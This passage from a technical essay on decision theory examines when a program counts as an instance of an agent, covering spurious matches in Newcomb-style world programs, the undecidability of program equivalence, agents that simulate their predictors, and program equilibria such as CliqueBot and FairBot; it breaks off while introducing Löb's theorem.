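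If the paper reads 1, the same reasoning again leads the agent to choose 2, and it gets 0 instead of 10. The reasoning relied on the agent's choice matching the number on the paper, and this time choosing 2 breaks that match.

Even an agent that correctly identifies its instances by this criterion cannot choose the option that comes out best. If it returns 1, the paper that reads 1 matches and counts as an instance, and the dependence then makes 2 the better option. If it returns 2, the paper doesn't match, so only the agent's own call varies, and 1 is the better option. The problem therefore remains even if the agent in the second case misapplied the criterion by treating a paper that reads 1 as equivalent to an agent that returns 2.

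If the paper reads 2, there are instead two stable outcomes. If the agent returns 2, the paper counts as an instance of the agent, and returning 2 then looks best. If the agent returns 1, the paper is irrelevant, and returning 1 then looks best, by 1,010 to 1,000. The criterion endorses either choice, although returning 2 yields 10 less.

Both results arise because the agent is supposed to find its instances before it knows its decision, but whether the paper is an instance depends on that decision. The program `agent2()` in Newcomb's problem is different, because one can show that it matches the agent without knowing which output they share.

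Someone in the thread suggested that this problem might disappear for agents that face several situations, since a program would then have to act the same way as the agent in every situation to be equivalent to it. Nesov replied that one can treat the whole policy as the agent's single decision, and a piece of paper can still happen to have the same policy written on it. Chance matches become rarer as policies grow. With *m* moves and *n* observations, the chance that a random table matches is 1 in *m*ⁿ, so with two moves it falls from 1 in 1,024 for ten observations to about one in a million for twenty.

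The chance that a random table matches an agent's outputs never reaches zero, and the world contains many tables. Among a million random tables that assign one of two actions to each of ten observations, about 977 would match any given agent. People also don't fill in tables at random. "Refuse every offer" is a natural rule, and an agent that adopts it will match every other agent that follows it.

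A match also has the same consequences when it is rare. The paper game works the same way with a ten-row table if the bonus requires a 2 in every row of the table and the wage requires a policy with a 1 in every row. An agent that counts a matching table of 2s as an instance will choose ten 2s and give up the wage.

### When the match is a number in the code

The world program's own code can contain chance matches. In `world()`, Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem, the code for each box tests whether `agent() == 2`, that is, whether the agent takes both boxes. Suppose someone analyses the program and proves that `agent()` returns 2. The number 2 in each test is then provably equal to `agent()`. If the reasoner replaces everything that is provably equal to the agent, the result is:

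```
def dependence(d):
    box_b = 0 if d == d else 1000000
    box_a = 1000 if d == d else 0
    return box_a + box_b
```

The test `d == d` is true for every decision. So the reasoner values taking one box at 1,000, the same as taking both, and concludes that the agent lost nothing by taking both. The correct value of taking one box is 1,000,000. The table shows how the values for an agent that actually returns 2 depend on what the reasoner replaces.

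| Parts replaced by the decision | Value of taking both boxes | Value of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own act | 1,000 | 0 |
| The act and the prediction | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The act, the prediction and the number 2 in each test | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first row is the causal decision theorist's dependence, and the second is the one that a defender of the criterion wants. In all three rows, putting the agent back into the gaps returns the original payoff of 1,000, which is the property Nesov described. This must happen because replacing part of a program with something that has the same output doesn't change the output of the whole. The property therefore constrains only the value of the option the agent takes. But the agent needs the dependence to value the options it doesn't take, and the property allows those options to have any value.

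The result also depends on how the programmer phrased the test. One could write the million as `1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0` and treat box A in the same way. The new program pays the same as the old one whether the agent returns 1 or 2. But its tests contain no 2, so the same reasoner now values taking one box at 1,000,000, which is correct. (The error moves to agents that return 1. For them, the reasoner replaces the 1 in each test and concludes that taking both boxes would also have paid a million.)

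An agent that is still deliberating usually avoids this mistake because it cannot yet prove what it will return. *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, a LessWrong post, explains that the agent can prove its action equals one of the possible constants, but not which one. Will Sawin sketched a reason in a comment on Nesov's post. If an agent that searches for proofs found a proof that it returns 2, it could refute "`agent()==1`" and therefore prove that returning 1 implies an enormous payoff. It would then return 1 to collect that payoff, contradicting the original proof. So if the agent's theory is consistent and it has time to extend the proof a little, it finds no proof of its own output.

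This ignorance also prevents an error in the paper game. An agent that can't prove it returns 2 can't prove that it matches a paper that reads 2, so it treats the paper as a fixed part of the world. It derives 1,010 for choosing 1 and 1,000 for choosing 2, and correctly chooses 1.

Nesov calls this protection "a bit flimsy". It works only because the agent does not know something true about itself, and a reasoner with more time can find it out. This is a serious weakness if the criterion is meant to define which processes an agent controls. What an agent controls should not shrink or grow with an onlooker's ability to predict it. (An agent that can prove its own output also faces the five-and-ten problem, in which it derives false consequences without replacing anything.)

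### Which parts may the agent replace?

One possible fix is a precise rule about replacement. A mathematician who writes on LessWrong as reavowed asked whether replacement could let an agent avoid reasoning about false statements altogether. The agent would replace a program *A* with 1 inside another program *B* and run the result, instead of assuming that *A* returns 1 and asking what follows for *B*. The result is an ordinary program, so running it involves no contradiction.

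A respondent argued that this leads back to the old problem. *A* may occur in *B* in a disguised form, as `agent()` does in `world2()`. To replace it there, one first has to rewrite *B* as an equivalent program *C* in which *A* appears openly. The respondent claimed that the following two statements are then equivalent:

1. *A*() = 1 provably implies *B*() = 2.
2. Some program *C* is provably equivalent to *B*, and *C* returns 2 once one replaces every exact instance of *A* in it with 1.

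The proof is short. Assume that the theory can check computations and proves that *A* and *B* both halt.

Suppose the second statement is true. The theory can prove that the altered version of *C* returns 2 by tracing its execution. It can also prove that if *A* returns 1, replacing *A* with 1 doesn't change the output of *C*, so *C* itself returns 2. Since *C* is provably equivalent to *B*, it follows that if *A* returns 1, then *B* returns 2, which is the first statement.

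Now suppose the first statement is true, and let *C* be this program:

```
def C():
    return 2 if A() == 1 else B()
```

If *A* returns 1, *C* returns 2, and *B* also returns 2 by assumption. If *A* returns anything else, *C* runs *B*. The theory can prove both cases, so *C* is provably equivalent to *B*. Replacing *A* with 1 turns the test into `1 == 1`, so *C* returns 2, which is the second statement.

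So replacement has the same defects as implication. If *A* in fact returns 2, the theory can prove that "*A*() = 1" is false, and a false statement implies every claim about *B*. The same proof shows that, for any number, there is some *C* that returns it after the replacement.

reavowed found a direct way to build such programs. Let *a* be the output of *A*. Let *B*′ be *B* with every exact instance of *A* swapped for some other program that also returns *a*. Then, for any number *x*, define

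> *C*() = *B*′() + *x* · (*A*() − *a*)

Since *A*() − *a* is zero, *C* is provably equivalent to *B*. But with 1 in place of *A*, *C* returns *B*′() + *x* · (1 − *a*), which can be given any value by choosing *x*, as long as *a* is not 1. For example, if the program is `world()` and the agent takes both boxes, then *a* is 2 and *B*′ returns 1,000, so the calculated value of taking one box is 1,000 − *x*. Setting *x* to −999,000 gives the correct value of 1,000,000, but setting it to 1,000 gives 0, and setting it to −999,999,999,000 gives a trillion. These values don't depend on where the agent appears in Newcomb's problem, because *B*′ contains no instance of *A* and the replacement affects only the term that was added to *B*.

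reavowed therefore proposed to drop the detour through *C*. The agent would start from *B* as given and replace only those subprograms of *B* that are provably equivalent to *A*. This blocks the construction, because *B* has no term with *x* in it. It also has a sensible consequence: if *B* contains neither *A* nor anything equivalent to *A*, the replacement leaves *B* exactly as it was. And it handles `world2()` correctly, where the predictor's `agent2()` is a subprogram that is provably equivalent to `agent()`.

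reavowed asked whether the restricted version still had the original problem. For programs like `world()` it does. The number 2 in each test is a subprogram too, if a trivial one, and it is provably equivalent to an agent that returns 2. If the rule requires the agent to replace all such subprograms, taking one box is worth 1,000, as before. If the rule merely permits replacement, the value is not even unique. Each test contains a call and a number. Replacing just one of them makes the test false, while replacing both or neither leaves it true. Depending on the selection, taking one box is worth 0, 1,000, 1,000,000 or 1,001,000. The restriction doesn't help in the paper game either, because `paper()` is a subprogram of `paper_world()`.

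The restriction also misses some real dependence. Suppose that the code of `agent()` is `return 1 + greedy()`, where `greedy()` does all the deliberating and returns 0 or 1. A compiler could simplify the test `agent() == 2` to `greedy() == 1`:

```
def world4():
    box_b = 0 if greedy() == 1 else 1000000
    box_a = 1000 if greedy() == 1 else 0
    return box_a + box_b
```

If the agent returns 2, no part of this program has the output 2. The rule therefore has nothing to replace and values taking one box at 1,000, although the agent's deliberation determines the contents of both boxes. To get the right answer, the agent has to undo the simplification by switching to an equivalent program. But if the agent may switch to any equivalent program, the construction with *x* is allowed again. The rule would have to allow one rewriting and forbid the other, even though both are provably correct.

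The respondent also raised the case of a world that is a grid of cells in the Game of Life, where each cell switches on or off according to the state of its neighbours, and the grid contains computers that run programs. It is unclear what a "subprogram" of such a world would be, or whether any definition in terms of cells would pick out the subprograms of those computers. reavowed agreed that this was a deep problem, but pointed out that functional decision theory has it too, since an agent that follows the theory must also find its own function in the grid. This is a fair reply to the charge that replacement created the problem, but it does not solve the problem.

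### Does it matter why the outputs match?

Unlike the paper, the predictor matches the agent for a reason. Nesov drew a similar conclusion from his objection, writing that either equivalence is the wrong relation or at least "the proof of equivalence shouldn't be irrelevant in the resulting dependence". He did not say how the proof should matter.

Requiring the match to be necessary rather than accidental is not enough to exclude things the agent does not control. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a function that outputs "cooperate" on some input does so of logical necessity. The program `return 2` also returns 2 of necessity, so if the agent returns 2, the two programs match in every possible world. The paper carries `return 2` rather than `return 1` by accident, but the predictor also runs `agent2()` rather than some other program by accident.

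A more promising rule would count a process as an instance of the agent only if one can prove that their outputs match without finding out what the output is. For example, if two calculators are both computing 6288 + 1048, one can prove that they will agree by studying how they add, without doing the sum. Proving that a calculator will agree with a price tag that reads 7336 requires doing the sum. Similarly, one can prove that `agent2()` matches `agent()` by comparing how they work, before anyone knows whether they return 1 or 2. But a proof that the agent matches a piece of paper that reads 2 is also a proof that the agent returns 2.

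This rule handles the examples so far. It excludes the paper and the number 2 in the tests of `world()`, and it keeps `agent2()`. If one also applies it to the rewriting of world programs, it separates the two rewritings that the restriction to subprograms could not. One can show that `1 + greedy() == 2` and `greedy() == 1` always agree without knowing what `greedy()` returns, but to show that *A*() − *a* is zero in the construction with *x*, one must first work out that *A* returns *a*. The deliberating agent avoided spurious dependence because it couldn't prove its own output, and the rule would forbid even a more powerful reasoner from using such a proof.

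The rule is only a sketch. A theory that can check computations eventually proves the output, so the rule has to classify individual proofs, and one theorem can have many proofs. Some proofs also reveal only part of the output. If the decision is a policy for ten observations, a proof of the match might reveal three of the moves but not the other seven.

The rule also seems to exclude too much in one case. Suppose a predictor runs `agent2()` on Monday, writes the result on a card, and consults only the card on Tuesday. This card replaces the paper in the paper game. If the agent chooses 1, the card reads 1 and the payoff is 10. If it chooses 2, the card reads 2 and the payoff is 1,000. So the agent should choose 2, whereas with a paper that reads 2 by accident it should choose 1. Yet the card and the paper show the same number, and any proof that the agent matches the card also reveals the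 agent's output.

The card and the accidental paper differ in how the number came to be written on them, but their text is identical, so no relation between the agent program and the program on the card can distinguish these cases.

The natural remedy is to start the world program early enough to include Monday. The card then gets its value from a call to `agent2()`, which the agent recognises as an instance. The card itself doesn't have to be an instance, just as the money in box B doesn't. If the world program starts on Tuesday, the card appears in it only as the number 2, with no link to the agent.

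But this makes the dependence sensitive to how one writes the world program. The versions that start on Monday and on Tuesday return the same payoff, so they are equivalent constant programs. A reasoner who is free to simplify can replace Monday's computation with its result, and then an accidental paper and a copied card lead to the same program. Nesov similarly argues that an agent that treats equivalent theories of a world as interchangeable, and doesn't know where they came from, has already lost essential data. The rule about proofs forbids the simplification, but it would help only if the agent starts with a description that includes the card's history.

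Agents often won't know that history. Suppose the agent in the paper game can't tell whether someone copied the number from a simulation of its decision or wrote it independently. Choosing 2 gains 990 if the number is a copy and loses 10 if it isn't, so the agent should choose 2 if it thinks the chance of a copy is above 1 per cent. It may reasonably act as though it controlled a paper that it probably doesn't control, because it is betting on the paper's history. The equivalence criterion, by contrast, would treat a matching paper as an instance even if the agent were certain that nobody had copied anything.

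The contents of a large table can be evidence of how it was made. Suppose one table in a hundred is a copy of the agent's policy, and people filled in the rest at random. If a table has one entry, with two possible moves, and it matches the agent's policy, the probability that the table is a copy rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. If it has ten such entries and they all match, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. So agreement across many inputs can be strong evidence of a link between two processes, even though the agreement isn't itself the link. But only someone who already knows the agent's policy can observe the match, and the agent doesn't know its policy while it is still choosing.

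One could also give up on a general definition. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* does this in response to criticism of functional decision theory by the philosophers Will MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz. It sets aside logical counterfactuals and the question of when two algorithms are the same in the abstract, and adopts a practical notion of equivalence. This may be enough for puzzles that state how each prediction came about. But a practical notion still has to treat the copied card and the accidental paper differently, and their code gives no basis for doing so.

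## Can an agent work out which programs are equivalent to it?

An agent that uses the equivalence criterion has to find the programs that compute its function, even when nothing in the world matches the agent by accident. No procedure can do this in every case. The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the task of telling from a program's code whether it will ever stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, retells the proof as a contest between an agent and a predictor. Suppose a universal predictor could tell whether any program halts. An agent could run this predictor on the agent's own code and then do the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no universal predictor can exist.

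Now take any program `h()` and any agent that halts, and write:

```
def after_h():
    h()
    return agent()
```

If `h()` halts, `after_h()` returns whatever `agent()` returns, so the two are equivalent. If `h()` runs forever, so does `after_h()`, and it is not equivalent to `agent()`. Applying a general test for equivalence to the agent to `after_h()` would therefore show whether `h()` halts. No method can do that for every `h()`, so there is no such test. The proof works even if the agent's entire code is `return 1`.

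Leaving out programs that might run forever removes the difficulty for constant programs, but not for policies. Suppose `policy(n)` returns a move for each observation *n*, and there is no limit on how large *n* can be:

```
def until_h(n):
    if h_halts_within(n):
        return other_move(n)
    return policy(n)
```

Here `h_halts_within(n)` runs `h()` for *n* steps and returns whether it stopped, and `other_move(n)` returns a move the policy doesn't make on observation *n*. Every part of this program halts. It agrees with the policy on every observation exactly when `h()` runs forever, so an equivalence test would again solve the halting problem.

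### Rice's theorem and degrees of undecidability

No procedure can decide which programs are equivalent to the agent. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which applies to any property that depends only on the partial function a program computes (partial because the program may run forever on some inputs). If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can decide which ones have it. Computing the same function as the agent is such a property, and so is cooperating on at least one input.

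Arbital's *Rice's Theorem* derives Rice's theorem from a fixed-point theorem, which states that any mechanical way of altering code leaves the function computed by at least one program unchanged. Suppose a procedure could decide whether the function a program computes has a certain property, which some programs' functions have and others lack. A mechanical alteration could then use this procedure to replace every program that has the property with one fixed program that lacks it, and every other program with one fixed program that has it. This would change the function computed by every program, which contradicts the fixed-point theorem.

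Some undecidable questions are harder than others. The *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts them by the quantifiers that one needs to state them:

- Σ₁ questions ask whether there is a number that passes some mechanical check. "Does `h()` halt?" is one, because it asks for a number of steps after which `h()` has stopped.
- Π₁ questions ask whether every number passes. "Does `until_h` always agree with the policy?" is one.
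- Π₂ questions ask whether for every number there is another number such that the two together pass.

Whether two programs compute the same partial function is a Π₂ question, because they do so exactly when, for every input and every number of steps after which either program halts with an answer, there is a number of steps after which the other halts with the same answer. It is also as hard as any Π₂ question. For any program `h` that takes an input, the program that runs `h(n)` and then returns `policy(n)` is equivalent to the policy exactly when `h` halts on every input, and whether a program halts on every input is known to be among the hardest questions in Π₂. So even an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about halting, could not decide equality.

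### Which cases are easier?

In the table, a search confirms a match if it eventually finds every true match, though it may be impossible to know in advance how long this will take. A question is "complete" if it is as hard as any question in its class.

| What one compares | Can a search confirm every match? | Can a search confirm every mismatch? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two constant programs known to halt | Yes | Yes | Decidable |
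| The agent and a constant program that may run forever | Yes | No | Σ₁-complete |
| Two policies that always halt, with unlimited observations | No | Yes | Π₁-complete |
| Any two programs with inputs | No | No | Π₂-complete |
| Two programs, for provable equivalence | Yes | No | Σ₁-complete |
| Two Boolean circuits | Yes | Yes | coNP-complete |
| Two lambda terms, for convertibility | Yes | No | Σ₁-complete |
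| Two simply typed lambda terms, for convertibility | Yes | Yes | Decidable, but extremely slow |

One can compare two halting constant programs by running both, but the agent can't use this method to reach a decision because one of the two programs is the agent itself. If `agent()` begins by running `agent()`, the inner run begins with another run, and no run returns. A step limit ends the regress, but the agent then learns nothing about its own output.

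An agent can test whether a program is provably equivalent to it by listing proofs in order of length and checking whether each one proves the equivalence. The search finds a proof if one exists and otherwise runs forever. For theories with enough arithmetic, no procedure can always detect that there is no proof. Slepnev's agent stops at a maximum proof length, so its test always finishes, but a failed search shows only that there is no proof within that length.

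A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs and no loops. It can represent a policy over finitely many observations. Trying every input settles whether two circuits are equivalent, but this takes 1,048,576 trials for 20 binary inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100. The problem is complete for coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "no" has a certificate that one can check quickly, in this case an input on which the circuits differ. A method that was fast for all circuits would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, since asking whether a circuit can ever output 1 amounts to comparing it with a circuit that always outputs 0. Equivalence is therefore decidable for a finite agent with a finite range of observations, but deciding it may take too long.

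Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure decides convertibility of lambda terms, the relation that Nesov proposed for his agents. Dana Scott and Haskell Curry later proved a counterpart of Rice's theorem: no procedure decides any property that convertible terms share, unless all terms have it or none do. Convertibility is decidable in the simply typed lambda calculus, which restricts which functions may take which arguments so that every reduction ends. A procedure can reduce both terms as far as possible and compare the results. But Richard Statman proved in 1979 that the time needed to decide convertibility in this calculus grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

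### Does a stricter criterion help?

Andrea Asperti showed in 2008 that program equivalence remains undecidable when equivalent programs must also have running times that grow at the same rate, even though a mismatch in running time could rule out many programs. As Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) explain, he considered sets of programs that he called complexity cliques. If a program belongs to such a set, so does every program that computes the same function and whose running time grows at the same rate. Asperti proved a version of Rice's theorem for these sets: no procedure decides membership in a clique unless the clique contains every program or none.

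A test for whether two programs compute the same function, with running times that grow at the same rate, would also solve the halting problem. Someone could use it to compare `policy(n)` with a program that runs `h()` and then returns `policy(n)`. If `h()` halts, it adds the same number of steps for every *n*, so the running time grows at the same rate. If `h()` runs forever, the program never returns anything. *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2019) generalises Rice's theorem to equivalence classes of programs and includes results about both time and memory.

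These theorems don't apply to relations that depend closely on a program's text, such as identity up to renaming or Moschovakis's relation between canonical forms, both of which are decidable. But such relations have a serious drawback for a theory of control, because they could exclude a predictor that always forecasts the agent correctly but whose programmer wrote the same method in a different style.

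### Does an agent need a complete test?

The equivalence criterion can define control or form part of a method for choosing. Undecidability is only a small problem for the definition. `after_h()` either matches the agent or doesn't, whether or not anyone can find out, just as `h()` either halts or runs forever. People also don't reject ordinary causation just because nobody can trace all the effects of an act.

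A method needs tests that an agent can carry out, but they don't have to be complete. They do have to be *sound*, meaning that they never report a match between programs that differ. An agent with a sound but incomplete test will treat some of its instances as fixed parts of the world. In `world2()`, missing the predictor costs the agent $999,000. Over unlimited observations, every sound test must miss some matching policies, since a test that missed none could be combined with a search for mismatches to decide equivalence. But this doesn't mean that the test will miss a particular predictor. Someone who builds a predictor by copying the agent's code usually leaves a short proof that the two agree. (Soundness also provides no protection against the accidental paper, which really does match.)

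Undecidability is a weak objection to the criterion if an agent can usually find proofs that the predictors it meets are equivalent to it. A harder problem is that the agent's search for proofs affects its decision. The order in which it learns about other programs can determine its output, and therefore the output of a program that predicts it.

### A simulator and a correlator

*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a LessWrong post whose title abbreviates causal, ambient and updateless decision theory, separates two ways of learning about a program. It divides an agent into three modules:

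1. The *simulator* runs a constant program for a limited number of steps and reports its output, or reports that the output is unknown.
2. The *correlator* looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, that two programs agree because their code has a similar structure.
3. The *executive* divides time between the other two modules, tries to prove what the payoff would be for each option, and returns the best option it finds.

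The simulator and correlator can use each other's results. If the simulator finds that `a()` returns 5, the correlator can replace `a() + b()` with `5 + b()`. If the correlator proves that `a()` and `b()` return the same value, the simulator can evaluate the test `a() == b()` without running either.

The post defines a causal decision theorist as an agent with a simulator but no correlator. Such an agent runs each function in the world program for a share of its available steps and replaces any function that doesn't finish with an unknown. It can't simulate itself, so its own output and the output of any copy are always unknowns. The agent assigns probabilities to the other unknowns and chooses the output that yields the most on average. In `world2()`, it leaves `agent2()` unknown, so it takes both boxes.

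A commenter asked whether the agent would have to pick one call at random as itself in a prisoner's dilemma where the world program calls the same `agent()` twice. The reply was that even a causal reasoner knows it influences both calls and therefore cooperates. Modeling a separate copy requires giving the second function a different name, so the definition depends on names. But a causal decision theorist would defect against a copy in another room whatever the programmer had called it. The definition therefore fits causal decision theory only for world programs that name each physical process separately.

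The post's discussion also covers how much knowledge the correlator needs. Its designer suggested that all proofs of agreement reduce to running code and comparing source code, but the commenter disagreed. Suppose the agent's last line is `return f() + g()`, the predictor's is `return g() + f()`, and neither `f()` nor `g()` is short enough to run. The two lines always return the same value, but their text differs and there is no output to compare. The usual way to prove that they agree is with a theorem prover that can use the fact that the order of addition doesn't matter.

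The designer replied by deriving that law from a recursive definition of addition:

```
plus(m, 0)   = m
plus(m, n+1) = plus(m, n) + 1
```

Unfolding the definition of `plus` shows that the programs `plus(m+1, n)` and `plus(m, n+1)` both return *m* + 1 when *n* is 0, and that both results increase by 1 whenever *n* does. The two programs therefore have the same code once unfolded, and a similar comparison then shows that `plus(m, n)` equals `plus(n, m)`.

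This argument goes beyond comparing code, because it assumes that two programs that satisfy the same recursive equations agree on every number, which is a form of mathematical induction. Rewriting lacked this step in the case of merge sort and insertion sort. The commenter then asked how the agent would get from the general law to `f() + g()`. The designer conceded that the correlator would have to evaluate and compare arbitrary pieces of code, including code that appears nowhere in the world program. The correlator is then a general theorem prover with a length limit, much like Slepnev's proof search. Treating it as a separate module doesn't make equivalence easier to detect, but it lets us ask which module should run first.

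### When the agent can simulate its predictor

The order matters in a version of Newcomb's problem that *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits to Gary Drescher. The predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't simulate it in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons. The agent can run the predictor's whole program. The world program is `world2()` again, with `predictor()` in place of `agent2()`.

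If the agent simulates the predictor first, it then treats the contents of box B as fixed and takes both boxes, whichever number `predictor()` returned. A predictor that correctly predicts this returns 2, the number for taking both, and the agent gets 1,000.

Suppose the agent compares code first, and proves that `agent()` and `predictor()` return the same value before it knows what that value is. It then treats the forecast as varying with its decision, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000.

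The agent and the predictor return the same output whichever module runs first, so under extensional equivalence the predictor is an instance of the agent in both cases. Yet the agent earns $999,000 less if it simulates first. It can't correct the mistake by comparing code afterwards. If it knows that `predictor()` returns 2 and proves that `agent()` returns the same output, it has proved its own output before deciding. A consistent agent of this kind can't do that if it has time to extend the proof.

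*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* proposes that the executive start with low limits for both modules and raise them gradually. The post's predictor has nearly the same code as the agent, but it has a lower limit on simulation and predicts two-boxing if it can't prove one-boxing. The post expects the correlator to prove early on that the two agree. This is plausible, but the post gives no proof. Because the limits differ, the agent and the predictor are only sure to agree if the agent stops searching before the predictor's limit matters. But the agent stops searching when it finds this very proof, so the argument is circular. (Löb's theorem, which concerns statements that a theory can prove to follow from their own provability, sometimes turns such circles into valid proofs.)

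*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works out two exact cases using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. One party has enough computing power to search every proof in Peano arithmetic. The other has less computing power but stronger axioms, and searches ZFC proofs only up to a maximum length.

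If the agent uses ZFC, it takes one box. Its search is bounded, so Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent does by tracing the search. ZFC can prove this, and also that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, so the agent can prove that box B is full exactly when it takes one box. It then looks for proofs of the best payoffs first. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that either option yields 1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000.

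If the parties swap theories, the agent takes both boxes. The predictor's search is now the bounded one, so the agent can trace it in Peano arithmetic and find the prediction. If the prediction is one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both yields 1,001,000. If it is two-boxing, the agent proves that taking both yields 1,000 and finds nothing better. The predictor can prove all this in ZFC, so it leaves box B empty.

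A commenter on the post noted that two-boxing is arguably right in this case, because the agent's theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. As far as the agent can tell, the predictor might be unreliable. This is a reasonable defence, since the agent then has no grounds to expect the prediction to match its decision. But the commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 1,000,000.

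Undecidability doesn't cause the loss. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* restates both cases with oracles, and the results are the same. The losing agent in that version has an oracle stronger than one that answers every halting question.

The weaker predictor also creates a difficulty for extensional equivalence. An agent whose code is `return 1` computes the same function as one that returns 1 only after a calculation too long for the predictor to analyse. But a predictor that assumes two-boxing unless it can prove otherwise fills the box for the first agent and leaves it empty for the second, so the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares defended Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes, but here it also depends on how the agent decides. They could reply that this isn't the original problem,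 because the predictor was wrong about the slower agent. However, a predictor with limited resources will always be wrong about some agents, and an agent that wants the $1,000,000 has to reason in a way the predictor can analyse.

The stronger reasoner can also lose to a player that isn't equivalent to it. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the other player is an excellent predictor chooses 9. The predictor foresees this and chooses 1, because anything higher would earn it nothing.

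### How early should the agent decide?

Nesov suggests that the agent should decide before it has simulated the predictor. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it can prove it, and forecasts two-boxing otherwise. The agent adds a rule that if it proves within *M* steps that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it takes both boxes. Such a proof would make the forecast wrong, so if both sides reason soundly, the agent never finds one within *M* steps. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and it needs only this conditional to choose one box.

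Wei Dai objected that an agent that searches all proofs up to some length must eventually find the one that simulates the predictor. Nesov answered that *M* is very small compared with what the agent could compute, so the agent decides long before it reaches that proof. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. Nesov had no complete algorithm, but suggested applying the rule to all sorts of facts. He added that a good candidate definition of gaining control over an event is making it unpredictable on its own but predictable given the agent's decision.

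This would be a different account of control from the equivalence criterion, because it doesn't require the event to compute the agent's function. It also makes control depend on what the agent has proved so far. That seems wrong for a definition, since the predictor's program doesn't change when the agent learns more about it. But this dependence explains why simulating the predictor can leave the agent worse off. Nesov listed proving that both the agent and the predictor choose one-boxing as an open problem.

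Even an agent that tries to decide early may be too slow if it searches for proofs by brute force. Suppose a predictor runs the agent for *N* steps and predicts two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. A proof about this world has to specify *N*. If *N* is about a trillion and has no description shorter than its binary form, specifying it takes about 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings, so an agent that tries them all runs out of time before it reaches a useful proof.

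*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) replaces proof with a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy for acting on the beliefs the inductor will have after running much longer. The predictor has more time than the agent spends choosing the policy, so it can work out which policy the agent chose. But the agent has more time in total, so it can later see exactly what the predictor forecast. The best policy is to predictably take one box, and the agent keeps to it after seeing the forecast.

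Demski calls this a "dirty trick" because it depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are close to arbitrary, and it may adopt a foolish policy. If it chooses too late, it already knows the forecast and takes both boxes. His results apply as the available time grows without limit, and they provide no rule for choosing the moment in a particular case. Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage in which an early state of the inductor would decide how to use a later one to choose the action. Martín Soto replied that extra stages don't remove the trade-off. He thinks no general solution is possible, because an agent would already have to know which information to ignore.

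## Can programs that read each other's code cooperate without being identical?

An agent that counts a predictor as an instance of itself needs a proof that the two are equivalent. Programs that can read each other's code have other ways to coordinate. In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns a move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

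The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma played once. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent program is now a policy, a function from opponents' source codes to moves, so two programs can make the same move in one pairing and still compute different functions.

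### A program that cooperates only with its own text

Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 each described a program that later writers call CliqueBot:

```
def cliquebot(other):
    return C if other == source_code(cliquebot) else D
```

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own text. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces an opponent that defects and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

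Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare texts can sustain many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that these programs can sustain any outcome whose payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to.

These equilibria are fragile. If one player renames a variable, adds a comment or translates the program from Python into C++, each program fails to find its own text in the other and defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that a player could add a list of acceptable texts, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

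Even two programs that compute the same function can fail to cooperate. Suppose one player adds a comment to CliqueBot but leaves it checking for the original text. The new version makes the same move as the original against every opponent. But when the two play each other, they receive different inputs. The new version reads the original text and cooperates, while the original reads the text with the comment and defects, so the new version gets 0 and the original gets 3.

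### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it:

```
def fairbot(other):
    if peano_arithmetic_proves("other(fairbot) == C"):
        return C
    return D
```

If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such programs *unexploitable*. (A real program can't search every possible proof, so this version is an idealisation.)

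Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so one might expect both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "Peano arithmetic proves P". The theorem is:

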